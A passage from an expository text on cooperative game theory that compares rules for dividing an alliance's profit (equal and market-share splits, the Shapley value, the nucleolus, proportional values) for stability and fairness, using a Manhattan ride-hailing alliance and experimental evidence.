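The merger test also applies to the other rules. If Lyft and Via merged before the alliance formed, the merged company could save 6,593.4 units without Uber.

| Rule | What it divides | Lyft and Via together, as two firms | As one firm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | joint profit | 14,831 | 11,123 | −3,708 |
| Equal split | surplus | 7,512 | 7,487 | −25 |
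| Market-share split | joint profit | 7,097 | 7,097 | 0 |
| Market-share split | surplus | 6,606 | 7,164 | +558 |
| Shapley value | – | 7,361 | 7,487 | +126 |

An equal split of the joint profit always discourages mergers and rewards splitting, since a firm that registers as two companies collects two shares. Under an equal split of the surplus, the effect of a merger depends on which firms merge. Uber and Lyft would gain 253 by merging, because they gain more from cooperating with each other than Lyft and Via do.

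The market-share split passes the test only when it divides the joint profit. If it divides the surplus, merging Lyft and Via moves 819.3 units from the surplus into the merged firm's stand-alone profit. The two firms then keep all of those units, whereas they would have received only 31.9% of them as shares of the surplus. Sharing in proportion to stand-alone profit also fails the test, and would give the merged firm 629 more. The result of Ju and colleagues applies only to claims that add up when firms merge, as customer numbers do but stand-alone profits usually don't.

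Under the Shapley value, a firm's owners can gain or lose by splitting it in two. Suppose A and B earn 1 together and nothing alone, so each receives 1/2. If A splits into two units and B needs both, the three receive 1/3 each, and A's owners now have 2/3. If B needs only one of the units, each unit receives 1/6, because it adds value only when it joins after B and before the other unit. A's owners then have 1/3. An owner of two indispensable patents would therefore want to put them in separate companies, while an owner of two interchangeable warehouses would want to keep them in one.

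*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) proves that any rule that uses only coalition values and ignores the firms' names will sometimes let firms gain by merging or splitting. The proof uses one alliance of three firms. Alone, firms 1 and 2 earn 1 each and firm 3 earns 2. Firms 1 and 2 earn 4 as a pair, each of the other pairs earns 3, and all three together earn 6.

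If firms 1 and 2 merge, the result is one company worth 4 and another worth 2. Merging two of three identical firms that earn 2 alone, 4 in pairs and 6 together would produce the same two companies. Identical firms receive 2 each, so the merged company must receive 4. Firm 3 therefore receives 2, and firms 1 and 2 also receive 2 each because they are interchangeable.

If firms 2 and 3 merge instead, the result is a company worth 3 facing a company worth 1. The same two companies would result if three of four identical firms merged, where the four earn 1 each, 2 in pairs, 3 in threes and 6 together. Each of the four receives 1.5, so the merged company must receive 4.5. But firms 2 and 3 received only 4 between them before they merged. The market-share split of the joint profit avoids the contradiction because it uses customer numbers, which do not appear in the coalition values.

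Firms can also coordinate without merging. Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations*, study partners that remain separate players but promise to cooperate only when all of them are present. They find that the equal split of the joint profit is the only symmetric rule under which partners never gain by forming or dissolving such a partnership. If Lyft and Via made this promise, their combined Shapley value would rise from 7,361 to 7,785, at Uber's expense. This overstates the danger somewhat, since in the model neither partner could earn anything without the other.

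### Compromise rules

An alliance that wants to use the Shapley value but guarantee every member something can mix it with an equal split of the joint profit. It deducts a fixed percentage of each firm's Shapley value and divides the total equally among the firms. Casajus and Huettner later proved, in a 2014 paper, that with three or more firms these mixtures are the only rules that satisfy full distribution, symmetry and a weaker form of monotonicity, which requires that a firm's payment not fall if its marginal contributions and the joint profit all stay the same or rise.

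In Manhattan, a levy of 10% would cut Uber's gain from 1,019.8 to 272.9, and with a levy of more than about 13.7%, Uber would do better alone.

The *proportional Shapley value* of Béal and colleagues is a compromise in the other direction, favouring the larger firms. It divides each Harsanyi dividend in proportion to the members' stand-alone profits, whereas the ordinary Shapley value divides it equally. It would give Uber 82.7% of the 1,375.9 units that Uber and Lyft gain as a pair.

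Béal and colleagues find that a single axiom separates the two values. Both distribute the full profit, satisfy a weakened form of additivity, and keep the other firms' payments the same when a member that adds only its stand-alone profit leaves. They differ in how they divide a change in the joint profit when all the other coalition values stay the same. If the Manhattan firms together earned 300 units more than forecast, the proportional version would give Uber 211.8 of them, Lyft 44.4 and Via 43.8, while the Shapley value would give each firm 100.

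The proportional Shapley value is undefined if, acting alone, one member would make a profit and another a loss, or any member would earn nothing. Béal and colleagues recommend it for farmers who pool their land and labour, because it divides the harvest in proportion to the land. I find that example less persuasive than they do, since a farmer with a tiny plot may work as hard as everyone else.

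Feldman (2002), in *A Dual Model of Cooperative Value*, treats equal and proportional gain as the two basic models of fairness and studies a *proportional value* that extends the second. It changes Myerson's axiom from equal amounts to equal percentages: if Via's departure would cut Uber's payment by 3%, Uber's departure must cut Via's by 3% too. With two firms, both proportional rules divide the surplus in proportion to stand-alone profit. In Manhattan they are still close to each other:

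| Gain from cooperating | Uber | Lyft | Via |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1,019.8 | 845.8 | 741.5 |
| Shapley value with a 10% levy | 272.9 | 1,211.9 | 1,122.4 |
| Proportional Shapley value | 1,571.5 | 539.5 | 496.3 |
| Proportional value | 1,562.1 | 545.9 | 499.2 |

### Does the Shapley value always beat going alone?

The Shapley value gives every firm at least its stand-alone profit under a condition called *superadditivity*, which means that two groups that merge earn at least as much as they did separately. A firm that joins any coalition then adds at least its stand-alone profit, so the average of its contributions is at least that large. A firm that never adds more than its stand-alone profit gains nothing from cooperating.

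A positive surplus does not guarantee that every firm gains under the Shapley value. In the earlier freight example, A and B can save 50 together, but the saving drops to 30 when C joins. Suppose no shipper saves anything alone, and C saves nothing in a pair with A or B. The three then have a surplus of 30, but under the Shapley value C pays 6.7 and A and B receive 18.3 each. C would do better alone, and A and B would get 25 each without C. If the trustee instead sets the value of the three at 50, the most they can save under any arrangement, C pays nothing and A and B receive 25 each.

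The table compares the rules on the axioms and this guarantee. It assumes that market shares are fixed in advance and that a merged firm's share is the sum of the merging firms' shares.

| Property | Equal split of joint profit | Equal split of surplus | Market-share split of joint profit | Market-share split of surplus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
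| Symmetry | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Additivity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Null player receives nothing | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Nullifying player receives nothing | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Dummifying player receives its stand-alone profit | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Merging never pays | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Splitting never pays | no | no | yes | yes, if superadditive | no |
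| No firm does worse than alone | no | yes, if the surplus is not negative | no | yes, if the surplus is not negative | yes, if superadditive |

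## Checking that no firm or group will leave

An alliance can break up even if every firm earns more in it than it would alone, because some members may do better by leaving together. Lyft and Via would gain 819.3 units by pooling only with each other. If their combined gain from an alliance with Uber is smaller, they are better off without Uber, even if each earns more in the alliance than it would alone.

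A division is *stable* if it pays out the whole joint profit and gives every coalition at least its coalition value. Game theorists say such a division is in the *core*. For three firms, this means checking six amounts: the payment to each firm and the combined payment to each pair.

Checking that a pair will not leave also limits how much the third firm can receive. In Manhattan, Uber and Lyft can earn 18,150.0 without Via, and all three earn 22,246.4, so Via can receive at most the difference, 4,096.4. Applying the same check to each pair limits the gain over working alone to 1,787.9 for Uber, 1,439.9 for Lyft and 1,231.3 for Via. No firm's gain can be negative, because it would then earn more alone. Many divisions of the 2,607.2 surplus fit these limits, so stability does not determine a single division.

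Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, show that these limits work for groups of any size. They consider three towns that could build a joint water supply for $10.6 million. If no group of towns pays more than its own separate supply would cost, then every group pays at least what it costs to add that group to the others, and the reverse is also true. In a stable division, therefore, nobody subsidises anybody else. Dividing the cost by population is not stable, because it charges the largest town $7.07 million when the town could supply itself for $6.5 million. Dividing it by water use is not stable either, because it charges that town $7.42 million.

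### A test for equal and market-share splits

The same short proof works for the equal split and the market-share split. A coalition receives the whole alliance's average profit per member under an equal split, or per customer under a market-share split. It can therefore do better by leaving only if it would earn more per member, or per customer, than the whole alliance does. The same argument applies to the surplus if the firms divide that instead, because each firm keeps its stand-alone profit whether it stays or leaves.

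An equal split is stable if no coalition could earn more profit per member on its own than the full alliance earns. For a market-share split, the same test uses profit per percentage point of market share.

| Coalition | Joint profit per member | Joint profit per point of market share | Surplus per member | Surplus per point of market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 13,865.1 | 203.6 | 0 | 0 |
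| Lyft | 2,909.0 | 159.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Via | 2,865.1 | 210.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber and Lyft | 9,075.0 | 210.1 | 688.0 | 15.9 |
| Uber and Via | 8,948.8 | 219.1 | 583.7 | 14.3 |
| Lyft and Via | 3,296.7 | 206.7 | 409.7 | 25.7 |
| All three | 7,415.5 | 222.5 | 869.1 | 26.1 |

Uber would leave under an equal split of the joint profit, because it would earn far more alone than its share. Under the other three splits, no firm or group would gain by leaving. The margin is narrow for a market-share split of the surplus, which gives Lyft and Via just 12.4 units more than they could gain as a pair. If the model overstates the joint profit by as little as 0.2%, or if Uber's true market share is half a percentage point higher, Lyft and Via would do better without Uber.

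A trustee without estimates for every coalition can use a simpler condition. If the value per customer never falls as the pool grows, no smaller group has more value per customer than the full alliance, so a market-share split of the joint profit is stable. The split can also be stable when this condition fails. In Manhattan, the value per point of market share falls from 210.7 for Via alone to 206.7 for Lyft and Via together, but the split is still stable because the full alliance has the highest figure.

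Dividing the surplus in proportion to stand-alone profit is unstable. It gives each Manhattan firm a 13.3% gain, but Lyft and Via can gain 14.2% by pooling only with each other, so they would receive 52.8 units less in the alliance than as a pair.

The Belgian fruit traders, who divide their savings by pallets, also came fairly close to the point where a group would gain by leaving. Based on Defryn and colleagues' figures for eight weeks, the two smaller traders together received €804 and could have saved €757 without the largest trader, so the division was stable by €47. On one of the days, two of the traders would have saved more without the third. Defryn and colleagues think such a rare, short-lived problem need not endanger the alliance, which seems right, since firms are unlikely to reorganise a delivery service over one day's savings.

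### A test for the Shapley value

The Shapley value is stable if each firm's marginal contribution never falls as the group it joins grows. Game theorists call such an alliance *convex*. Shapley proved this in 1971, and the proof uses only the orders in which firms can join.

Take any coalition, such as Lyft and Via, and any order in which all three firms might join. Each member of the coalition receives what it adds when it joins. If only the coalition's members had joined, in the same order, each would have joined the same group or a smaller one, and so would have added no more. The amounts they would have added sum to the coalition's own value. The coalition therefore receives at least that value in every order, and so also on average.

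Manhattan meets the condition because each firm's contribution in the six joining orders rises as the group it joins grows. The smallest increase is 64.0 units, so the condition could fail if the estimates are modestly wrong. The Shapley value could still be stable in that case, because it gives every pair at least 489.8 units more than the pair could earn without the third firm.

In the example of the lecturer with three hosts, the condition fails but the Shapley value is still stable. The condition fails because New York adds $120 to the savings when it joins Boston, but only $90 when it joins Boston and Chicago. The Shapley value gives New York and Boston $135 together, more than the $120 they could save as a pair. The equal split gives them exactly $120, so it is barely stable.

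*Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* reaches the same conclusion about Manhattan by a different method. It compares each firm's Shapley value in the full three-firm alliance with its Shapley value in each two-firm alliance it could join, and finds that every firm does better in the full alliance. This is enough to prove stability, because the Shapley values in a two-firm alliance add up to what the pair can earn, so any pair would earn less by leaving. The comparison also shows that no pair would object to admitting the third firm.

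### Alliances with no stable division

Sometimes no division of the savings is stable. Suppose three shippers each have half a truckload going to the same place, and a truck costs 100. Any two of them can share one truck and save 100. All three together need two trucks, so they pay 200 instead of 300 and also save 100. However they divide this saving, some pair receives at most 66.7 in total and could save 100 by leaving.

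If cooperating with another firm never lowers anyone's total, three firms have a stable division exactly when the gains of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the surplus. The limit is twice the surplus because adding up the three pair conditions counts each firm's gain twice. In Manhattan, the pair gains add up to 3,362.5 and twice the surplus is 5,214.4, so a stable division exists. For the three shippers, the pair gains add up to 300 and twice the surplus is 200, so none exists.

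Young and colleagues show that an alliance can have no stable division even when every added member raises the total. In their example, seven identical users save 63 together, or 9 each, while any five of them save 48, or 9.6 each. Dividing the 63 unequally doesn't help, because the five users with the smallest shares would then receive less than 45 together. An alliance of identical members therefore has a stable division only if the equal split is stable.

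The alliances in these examples are unstable because the benefit per member peaks before everyone has joined. The cost per shipper is 100 for one shipper, 50 for two and 66.7 for three. *Cost Allocation Rules for Elastic Single-Attribute Situations* (2015) studies alliances whose cost depends only on total demand, and calls the cost function *elastic* if the cost per unit of demand never rises as demand grows. Sharing an elastic cost in proportion to demand is always stable, because each group pays the full alliance's cost per unit, which is no higher than the group's cost per unit would be on its own. *On the core of cooperative queueing games* (2011) proves that if the function is not elastic, some alliance with that cost function has no stable division.

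Most systems for serving customers are elastic, including those where customers queue and those that turn customers away when full, but there are exceptions. *Resource Pooling and Cost Allocation Among Independent Service Providers* (Karsten, Slikker and van Houtum, 2015) examines hospitals that pool beds and maintenance firms that pool repairmen. Its model covers alliances that keep their existing staff and alliances that choose a new number of staff. The paper gives conditions under which a stable division exists and conditions under which adding a member makes nobody worse off, along with examples where these results fail. One possible reason is that repairmen come in whole numbers, so a pool that slightly outgrows its repairmen must hire another or make everybody wait longer, just as the third half-load needs a second truck.

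When many delivery firms cooperate, checking every coalition takes too long. *The Joint Network Vehicle Routing Game* describes a method called *row generation*, which either finds a stable division or proves that none exists. The computer starts with a short list of coalitions, finds a division that satisfies them, and then searches for a coalition that would still do better by leaving. It adds that coalition to the list and repeats the process until it finds no such coalition or no division can satisfy the whole list.

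### How often the rules fail

Schlicher and Lurkin compared the rules on random alliances in *Stable allocations for choice-based collaborative price setting*. They modelled companies that rent out e-bikes and e-scooters and set prices together. European competition law allows such agreements only in exceptional cases and requires the partners' combined market share to stay small, so in the model a cooperating group must keep its total market share unchanged. The group gains by raising some prices and lowering others, which moves customers to the operators that earn the most from them.

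For each group size, the study drew 10,000 random sets of costs, customer preferences and price sensitivity. Before cooperating, the operators charged competitive prices, meaning that none could gain by changing only its own prices.

| Stable divisions | 3 operators | 4 operators | 5 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit by market share | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint profit in proportion to stand-alone profit | 94.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
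| Shapley value | 96% | – | 90% |

The market-share split was stable in one case out of 10,000 for three operators and in none for larger groups. One of their worked examples shows why:

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trip | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Price before cooperating | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Profit per trip before cooperating | −2 | 4 | 14 |
| Market share before cooperating | 22.0% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
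| Stand-alone profit | −0.440 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Price when cooperating | 13.98 | 9.98 | 6.98 |
| Market share when cooperating | 1.2% | 3.2% | 25.5% |

Cooperation raises the joint profit from 0.019 to 1.787 because most customers switch to operator 3, which is the cheapest to run. All three operators now earn 5.98 per trip. If they divide the joint profit in proportion to their original market shares, each receives 5.98 for each of its original customers. Operator 3 used to earn 14 per customer, so its income falls from 0.199 to 0.085 even though it now carries almost all the traffic.

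The same problem arises in nearly every alliance of this kind. The partners' best prices give all of them the same profit per trip. Their total market share can't change, so they cannot raise everyone's profit per trip, and the new common figure must lie between the lowest and highest they earned before. The operator that earned most per trip therefore loses from a market-share split, unless all the operators earned the same before the alliance. In the single stable case, they probably earned almost the same.

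The market-share split fails in the simulation because cooperation there only moves customers around. In Manhattan, pooling raises the value per customer for everyone, and the market-share split of the joint profit is stable. The simulation result is therefore weaker evidence against market-share splits in general than it looks. Schlicher and Lurkin also did not test a market-share split of the surplus, which cannot leave any single operator worse off than it would be alone.

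The Shapley value is also unstable in the example. It gives the three operators 0.407, 0.392 and 0.989, so operators 1 and 3 together receive 1.396 but could earn 1.485 without operator 2. Operator 2 adds 0.670 when it joins operator 1 and 0.557 when it joins operator 3, but only 0.302 when it joins both. Most of the gain comes from moving operator 1's customers to operator 3, and operator 2 can replace either of them but is hardly needed when both are there. Schlicher and Lurkin find that alliances of this kind are not convex in general, so the Shapley value is not guaranteed to be stable.

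The example is extreme in that operator 1 sells below cost, which no operator would do at the competitive prices in the simulation. The split in proportion to stand-alone profit also gives absurd results in the example. The stand-alone profits add up to almost zero, so this rule would charge operator 1 a fee of 42.1 and pay 24.9 to operator 2. In the simulation, where every operator makes a profit alone, the same rule does almost as well as the Shapley value. The simulation's percentages depend on the range of costs and preferences from which the computer drew, so they are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting how often a real alliance would be stable.

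Proportional rules also fail in freight transport, though less often. Özener and Ergun (2008), in *Allocating Costs in a Collaborative Transportation Procurement Network*, study shippers that combine their orders to get better rates from one haulier, partly by cutting the distance that trucks drive empty. According to Cruijssen, about 25% of the cases they tested became unstable when the shippers shared costs proportionally.

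Return loads give a simple example of how a group can gain by leaving. Suppose a truck costs 100 in each direction, loaded or empty. Shippers A and B each send one load from a port to a city, and C sends one load from the city to the port. Each would pay 200 alone. Together they need two trucks, which cost 400, and C's load fills one of the return trips. If they split the cost by load, each pays 133.3. A and C then pay 266.7 together, but they could hire one truck without B for 200.

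The only stable division charges A and B 200 each and C nothing. A and C together must not pay more than 200 of the 400 total, so B must pay at least 200, and the same reasoning applies to A. C receives the whole saving because A and B compete to fill the same return trip. The Shapley value would let A and B save 33.3 each, but then either of them could offer C a better deal. A and B could avoid this competition by agreeing not to deal with C separately. They would then bargain as one firm, and an equal split of the saving between that firm and C would give C 100. The stability test checks whether any group would gain by leaving but doesn't account for such pacts, so members won't always accept a stable division.

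### When platforms check every ride

Dong and colleagues built a stability check into the matching software. Their Manhattan simulation covers 4 February 2023, the busiest day of that month for shared-trip requests. Every five minutes, the software looks for pairs of passengers who could share a car. The car must pick both up within ten minutes, and neither may travel more than 20% further than on a direct trip. The shared trip must also earn at least as much profit as two separate trips, after a 10% fare discount.

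When two platforms match their passengers for a shared ride, neither platform may be worse off than if it served its own passenger alone. Each must also receive at least what it would earn from a shared trip between its own passengers. The software then chooses the combination of allowed matches with the best total, counting both profit and passengers' waiting time.

| | Profit increase, Platform 0 | Profit increase, Platform 1 | Average wait (minutes) |
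|---|---|---|---|
| Each platform matches only its own passengers | 4.4% | 3.6% | 7.48 |
| Shapley value | 6.0% | 5.4% | 7.24 |
| All feasible matches, without a profit check | 5.6% | 5.4% | 7.11 |

The increases are relative to a market with no shared trips, so cooperating under the Shapley value adds 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points to what the platforms can achieve separately. Platform 0 earns more under the Shapley value than when the software can use every feasible match. This is possible because the software chooses matches every five minutes without information about later requests, and is also designed to shorten waiting times, so having more matches to choose from does not always increase the day's profit.

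Average waits were 7.39 minutes under the equal split and 7.41 under the market-share split, so passengers would hardly notice which rule the platforms used. Dong and colleagues describe the differences between the three rules as marginal.

Their comparison also changes both the rule and the amount being divided, because only the Shapley value divides the surplus. Both platforms will accept an equal split of the joint profit from a ride only if the surplus is at least as large as the difference between their stand-alone profits. In the earlier example, that difference is $8 and the surplus is only $4.

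We can roughly estimate how many rides each rule blocks from curves that Dong and colleagues loosely fitted to their results. With 100 requests waiting, a passenger has on average 0.96 possible partners on the same platform, and 1.71 if the platforms pool all requests. The market-share rule allows 1.12, the equal rule 1.43 and the Shapley value 1.49. The market-share rule therefore keeps about 20% of the extra partners that cooperation offers, the equal rule about 60% and the Shapley value about 70%. The Shapley value doesn't keep them all because each platform can still prefer a shared trip of its own.

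Checking every ride is much stricter than checking a year's total. Under an equal split, a platform loses on rides where its own passenger is the more profitable one and gains on the others. For two platforms with similar passengers, these losses and gains might roughly balance over a year, leaving both better off. The simulation blocks every ride on which a platform would lose, even if gains on other rides would offset the loss, so it probably understates how well equal and market-share splits would work in a contract settled once a year.

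### Rules that aim for stability

The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division that makes the smallest gain any coalition gets from staying as large as possible. A coalition's gain is what its members receive minus what they could earn by leaving. If several divisions tie, the second-smallest gain decides between them, and so on until only one division remains. If a stable division exists, the nucleolus is stable, because its smallest gain is at least zero.

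In Manhattan, Via would lose its entire gain by leaving, while Uber and Lyft would lose 1,231.3 minus Via's gain by leaving together. The smaller of these two losses is largest when both are 615.7, so Via gains 615.7. Uber and Lyft share the remaining 1,991.5. Uber and Via would lose 1,439.9 minus Lyft's gain by leaving together, and Lyft and Via would lose 1,787.9 minus Uber's gain. These two losses are equal if Uber gains 348.0 more than Lyft, so Uber gains 1,169.8 and Lyft 821.8.

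Finding the nucleolus for a larger alliance takes a series of linear programs, which are standard optimisation problems, and it is easy to stop too early. For the Belgian traders, Defryn and colleagues report a nucleolus of €846 for trader A, €757 for B and €464 for C, but their figures for the pairs imply about €656, €948 and €465. Both divisions give C half of the €930 that it adds to the alliance, and in both the smallest loss that any trader or pair would suffer by leaving is €465. Only the second division also makes the next-smallest loss as large as possible. The published calculation therefore seems to have stopped after the first round, giving A about €190 that should have gone to B.

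The *equal profit method* makes companies' savings, as a percentage of their old costs, as equal as possible while keeping the division stable. According to Cruijssen, Frisk and colleagues developed it for forestry companies after finding that they cared mostly about this percentage. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2022) describe both this method and the Shapley value for ride-hailing platforms in *Dissolving the Segmentation of a Shared Mobility Market*.

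Equal percentage gains are unstable in Manhattan, so the method moves money from Uber to Lyft and Via until those two have exactly what they could gain as a pair. Uber then gains 1,787.9, or 12.9% of its stand-alone profit, while Lyft gains 412.8 and Via 406.5, or 14.2% each. The next table shows which coalition is closest to leaving under each division and how much it would lose by leaving. A negative amount means the coalition would gain by leaving.

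| Division of the Manhattan profit | Closest to leaving | Loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the joint profit | Uber | −6,449.6 |
| Surplus in proportion to stand-alone profit | Lyft and Via | −52.8 |
| Equal profit method | Lyft and Via | 0 |
| Market-share split of the surplus | Lyft and Via | 12.4 |
| Market-share split of the joint profit | Via | 160.4 |
| Equal split of the surplus | Uber and Lyft | 362.2 |
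| Shapley value | Uber and Lyft | 489.8 |
| Nucleolus | Via, or Uber and Lyft | 615.7 |

The equal profit method leaves no room for error here, so Lyft and Via would have a reason to leave if their own estimates were even slightly higher than the trustee's. It also has no solution when no stable division exists, as was the case for the Belgian traders on one day. In a stable division, no firm receives more than it adds to the full alliance. Cruijssen's objection that the method gives a member that contributes nothing the same percentage as the one that contributes the most therefore applies only if the firms drop the stability condition.

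Schlicher and Lurkin propose the *market-share exchange rule* as a remedy for their pricing alliances. Each operator keeps the profit it makes at the new prices, and operators that gained market share pay those that lost it the same price for each unit of share. That price is the common profit per trip minus 1/β, where β measures how strongly customers react to prices. In the three-operator example, it is 5.98 − 2.78 = 3.20.

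| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit when cooperating | 0.074 | 0.190 | 1.523 |
| Payment for market share | +0.664 | +0.106 | −0.770 |
| Total | 0.738 | 0.296 | 0.753 |

This rule was stable in all 30,000 simulated cases, and Schlicher and Lurkin prove that it always is, because the price works like a market price. At 3.20 per unit, each group ends up with the market share it would have chosen if it could buy and sell freely. It could have chosen to trade nothing and keep its old market share, which is all it could do outside the alliance, so it must receive at least as much inside.

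Some groups gain little by staying. Operators 1 and 3, for example, receive 1.491 together and could earn 1.485 without operator 2. The rule also needs an estimate of how customers react to prices, and it suits only alliances that gain by moving customers between members. In Manhattan the gain comes from pooling, so there is no lost market share to compensate.

If no stable division exists, the partners can still make leaving more expensive, for example by writing an exit fee into their contract. Young and colleagues describe the smallest uniform tax on departing groups that would make some division stable. For the three shippers with half a truckload each, this tax is 33.3. A pair that left would then save 66.7 after tax, the same as the two would get from an equal split in the full alliance.

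### Stability and rewarding improvement

Young showed in 1985 that, for alliances of five or more firms, no rule can both always choose a stable division when one exists and ensure that no firm receives less when a coalition it belongs to becomes more valuable and nothing else changes.

His proof uses two alliances of five firms, A to E. In the first, C and E together earn 3, A, B and C earn 3, A, C and D earn 9, and B, D and E earn 9. A, B, D and E earn 9, and all five earn 11. Any other coalition earns only what the listed groups inside it can earn. The second alliance is the same except that A, B, D and E earn 12, and all five also earn 12.

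| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only stable division before the improvement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Only stable division after the improvement | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

B and D belong to both groups that became more valuable, yet each receives 1 less. After the improvement, A, B, D and E can earn the full 12 without C, so C must receive nothing. C and E can earn 3 as a pair, so E needs at least 3. A and B need at least 3 between them for the same reason, which leaves at most 6 for D. A and D need 9 together, so A must receive at least 3, and only 3 is left for B and E. E needs all of it, so B receives nothing.

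The Shapley value never lowers members' payoffs when their coalition becomes more valuable, because the increase can only raise their marginal contributions. It must therefore be unstable in at least one of the two alliances. In a convex alliance such as Manhattan, the Shapley value avoids this conflict if the improvement leaves the alliance convex, because it is then stable both before and after.

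Young and colleagues show that when a joint project costs more than planned and nothing else changes, the nucleolus can make some members pay less than before. They also consider a per-member version, which avoids this problem by dividing each coalition's gain or loss from leaving by its number of members before comparing coalitions. In their three-town example, the nucleolus saves each town $533,000, while the per-member version gives $800,000 to the middle town, which belongs to both pairs that can save money, and $400,000 to each of the others. But the per-member version can pay a town that adds nothing to any coalition's savings, and if no stable division exists, it can charge a town more than it would pay alone.

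## What people judge to be a fair division

Shapley's null player axiom rules out paying a member that adds nothing, but in experiments most people give such members something. In some of these experiments, people with no stake in the result divide money among others, and in some the members bargain over it themselves.

### Dividing other people's money

*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) reports an experiment at Brown University in which 286 people, mostly students, divided money among three others. They earned a fixed fee for each decision, so their choices did not affect their pay. They were in much the same position as a trustee who has complete data and is free to choose the rule.

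In one version, 85 subjects read about three musicians who could perform as a trio for $900. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. Nobody could perform alone.

| Division of the $900 | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Average answer | 374 | 296 | 231 |
| Shapley value | 400 | 300 | 200 |
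| Only stable division | 500 | 300 | 100 |

Each subject decided seven such cases, with different values for the duos. The average answers fell close to the line between the equal split and the Shapley value, so de Clippel and Rozen describe them as a mixture of the two and estimate the weight on the Shapley value. A levy on the Shapley values produces the same kind of mixture.

Two other versions used real recipients and a tenth of the amounts. Each recipient had an electronic basket of items such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, and baskets had value only in combination, for example by completing a pair of shoes. In the quiz version, recipients earned their items by answering trivia questions, while in the other they received baskets at random. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision in each session.

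| Source of the coalition values | Subjects | Weight on the Shapley value | Weight without habitual equal splitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | 84 | 37% | 52% |
| Chance | 105 | 37% | 60% |
| Musicians' fees | 85 | 61% | 73% |

The table leaves out 12 subjects who split the money unequally even when the three recipients were interchangeable. Habitual equal splitters, who divided the money exactly equally whenever the total was divisible by three, made up a third of the subjects in the quiz version, 40% in the chance version and 18% in the musicians version. The average weight therefore combines these subjects, who ignore the coalition values, with a larger group that goes more than halfway to the Shapley value.

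The subjects' answers did not depend on whether the recipients had earned their items or received them by luck, perhaps because the subjects could not see how hard the quiz was. The musicians' story moved the answers much closer to the Shapley value, although no real musician received any money. An alliance of firms resembles the musicians more than the baskets, so the higher weight on the Shapley value is probably the better guide. Students of economics and related subjects put about 20 percentage points more weight on the Shapley value, but this effect was only weakly significant and appeared only among those aged 20 or over.

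In one case, two recipients could earn the full amount without the third. Subjects still gave the third between 16% and 22% of the money on average, and only about three in ten gave that person nothing.

The answers from Brown don't show whether people combine the Shapley value with an equal split of the joint profit or with an equal split of the surplus. No recipient in these cases could earn anything alone, so the two splits were the same. The difference matters a great deal to firms. In Manhattan, putting 61% of the weight on the Shapley value and the rest on an equal split of the joint profit would leave Uber about 1,871 units worse off than going alone. If the rest went on an equal split of the surplus, Uber would gain about 961 units.

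### When one member could do well alone

*Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports two online experiments in which workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game. The experiments varied what each character could earn alone. After removing careless answers, d'Eon and Larson kept those of 75 people in one experiment and 74 in the other.

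The first experiment compared cases with the same Shapley value but different reasons for it. In one case, player A could earn 40 alone, B and C could earn 10 each, and any pair could earn 60. In another, nobody could earn anything alone, the pairs containing A could earn 45, and B and C could earn 15 together. The Shapley value is 30, 15 and 15 in both cases. The workers divided the gold much more unequally in the case where A's advantage came from what it could earn alone.

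In that case, 14 workers chose roughly 40, 10 and 10, the amounts the players could earn separately. Those amounts add up to the full 60, so there was no surplus to share. But in every case at least 25 of the 75 workers gave each player 20, even when A could earn twice that alone. An impartial judge can choose an equal split because A, unlike Uber in Manhattan, cannot refuse the deal and work alone.

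In some cases in the second experiment, the players' stand-alone earnings were a misleading guide to their contributions. In one, A could earn 10 alone and B and C nothing, while A and B could earn 40 together, B and C 20, and A and C 10. The Shapley value divides the 60 that all three could earn together into 25 each for A and B and 10 for C. Most workers instead gave A the most and treated B and C about the same. An equal split of the surplus also does this, giving A 26.7 and B and C 16.7 each. The workers paid close attention to what each player could earn alone and much less to what the pairs could earn.

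However, few workers applied any one rule consistently. D'Eon and Larson fitted a large family of rules to each person's answers, including the Shapley value, both kinds of equal split and mixtures of them. Even when they allowed the payments in each case to be off by 10 pieces of gold in total, they could describe only about 40% of the workers, most of whom had split equally every time.

The workers kept some of the axioms and broke others:

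| Property | How often the answers had it |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable players receive the same | 87% of divisions |
| A player who always adds at least as much as another receives no less | 89% in the first experiment, 96% in the second |
| A player who adds nothing receives nothing | 11% of divisions |
| Additivity | 58% of comparisons |

To test additivity, d'Eon and Larson raised every player's stand-alone earnings by 5 and left everything else, including the total to divide, unchanged. The change favoured nobody, so under additivity and symmetry no payment should change. Many workers changed their answers anyway. Among workers who did not always split equally, only 29% of the comparisons passed the test. Some workers may have divided the gold in proportion to stand-alone earnings, which would reduce A's part from 40 to 33.3 and then to 30 as the same amount is added to everyone's earnings.

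They also checked whether players receive at least as much when a coalition they belong to becomes more valuable. Young proved that no rule can have this property and also guarantee stability in larger alliances. When one player's stand-alone earnings rose, 97% of the workers gave that player at least as much as before. When a pair's earnings rose, 77% gave both members at least as much as before.

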